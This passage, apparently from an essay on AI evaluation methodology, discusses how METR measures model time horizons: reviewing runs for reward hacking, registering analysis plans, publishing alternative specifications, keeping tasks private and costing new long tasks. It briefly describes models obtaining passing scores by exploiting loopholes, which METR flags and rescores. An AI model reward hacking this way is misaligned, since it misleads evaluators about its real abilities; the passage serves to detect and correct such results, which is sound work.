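METR checks finished runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score by exploiting a loophole. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide on any new score. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, the limit on how much text it can process. Skipping these checks would inflate some horizons, but doing them means that people make decisions about a model after seeing its results. Publishing the horizon with and without the changed scores would show how much those decisions affect it.

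Registering a plan would not have suited METR's first exploration of the data, when nobody knew what the trend would look like. Kwa and colleagues had nine models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon doubled roughly every six months over both years but every three months in 2024 alone. They decided that neither figure could support a forecast, so they wrote the 66 very short tasks and extended the series back to 2019. A later fit to models since 2023, without the short tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, which METR judged consistent with the 207 days for the whole period. Collecting more data was better than choosing one of the two windows. A registered plan becomes more valuable once a series is established and each new point is published.

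METR already follows some of these rules. Its results page has a dated list of changes, keeps the estimates from the original suite available next to the current ones, and links to the raw data and code. METR's stated policy is to publish an estimate for any public model once it has one it can stand behind. This reduces the scope for holding back awkward results, though METR still decides when an estimate is good enough. Kinniment and colleagues also gave robustness checks their own section in METR's November 2026 update. The 3 March 2026 entry in the list of changes records that METR corrected a regularisation mistake. Showing each model's old and new horizons beside such an entry would let readers see the correction's effect without searching for a separate note.

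Critics can supply options that the original team did not consider. In November 2026, dprkay posted several new versions of METR's chart of Anthropic's progress in *dprkay's Shortform*, using an AI coding agent to help make them. One had no trend lines, another showed only public models, and others followed a single family of models. From these, dprkay concluded that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the points quite well. The 1.63 figure is within METR's interval around its estimate of 1.9, but dprkay's account of what happened is different.

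The exercise took one person little time, and it added specifications that a reader might well want. But dprkay chose them after looking at the chart and could see which lines fitted, which weakens the analysis. An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking for proposals before releasing new results. People who expect acceleration and people who doubt it could each nominate a few specifications, with reasons, and the evaluator could run them all on the next models.

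### Public results and private tasks

Outsiders can run new specifications only if they have the data. The reanalyses of METR's trend with other success-rate curves, growth curves and human times were possible because METR publishes the result of each run. But METR keeps most of the tasks private.

Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on the answers, accidentally or deliberately. It also stops outsiders from checking whether a task is fair, its scoring program works and its estimated length is plausible. These checks are worth having because METR found such faults in its own first suite.

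Keeping tasks secret gives only partial protection, because developers can train on similar work. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel points out that most tasks in the range that separated leading models in 2025 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. OpenAI had openly aimed its Codex models at those abilities. Goel doesn't accuse developers of training to improve their place on the chart, since they have other reasons to want these skills. Whatever the motive, such training would make horizons rise faster on these tasks than on work that developers train for less.

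Publishing the results of each run while keeping most tasks private is a sensible compromise. An evaluator could also let a few outside reviewers inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and release tasks once they are too easy to affect the trend. A panel can include a version without the public tasks. Barry considered leaving them out a reasonable choice in its own right, and doing so cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, so there is good reason to publish the figures with and without them each time.

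### Cheap options and expensive ones

The amount of work a panel takes depends almost entirely on which choices it varies. Refitting a trend with another window or growth curve takes a few minutes of computing. Testing one more model on METR's suite requires about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks of work. Adding new long tasks takes far more work, because people have to attempt them.

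*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The dollar figure may be too high, since it implies over $300 an hour, and Witkin reports that METR's earlier contractors were paid $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. The number of hours is probably too low, because success rates on METR's longest tasks were often below 50%. At that rate, getting two successes per task would require more than 200 attempts instead of 100. Even with two successes per task, the measured task lengths would have substantial error. Based on Barry's estimate of the noise between attempts, 20% of them would be off by more than a factor of two.

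Analysts are tempted to vary the choices that take the least work to change. Three time windows, 12 success-rate curves and two ways of averaging human times give 72 specifications with little extra work, but all 72 use the same tasks and the same people. How widely the options differ matters more than how many there are, so one task suite built by an independent group would probably add more to a panel than all the extra curves.

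A second group of people could provide useful evidence without attempting every task. For example, they could attempt 14 tasks of about ten minutes and 14 of about four hours, once each, which would take about 58 hours in total if every attempt succeeded. The test would compare the group's speed on long and short tasks, relative to the existing task lengths. If each existing length came from three successful attempts, the comparison would be accurate to within a factor of about two.

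An error of that size in the longest tasks would change METR's doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to either 113 or 155, so the study could rule out only large distortions. But it would test a choice that refitting cannot test, and it would take less than 2% of the hours needed to time the 50 new tasks.
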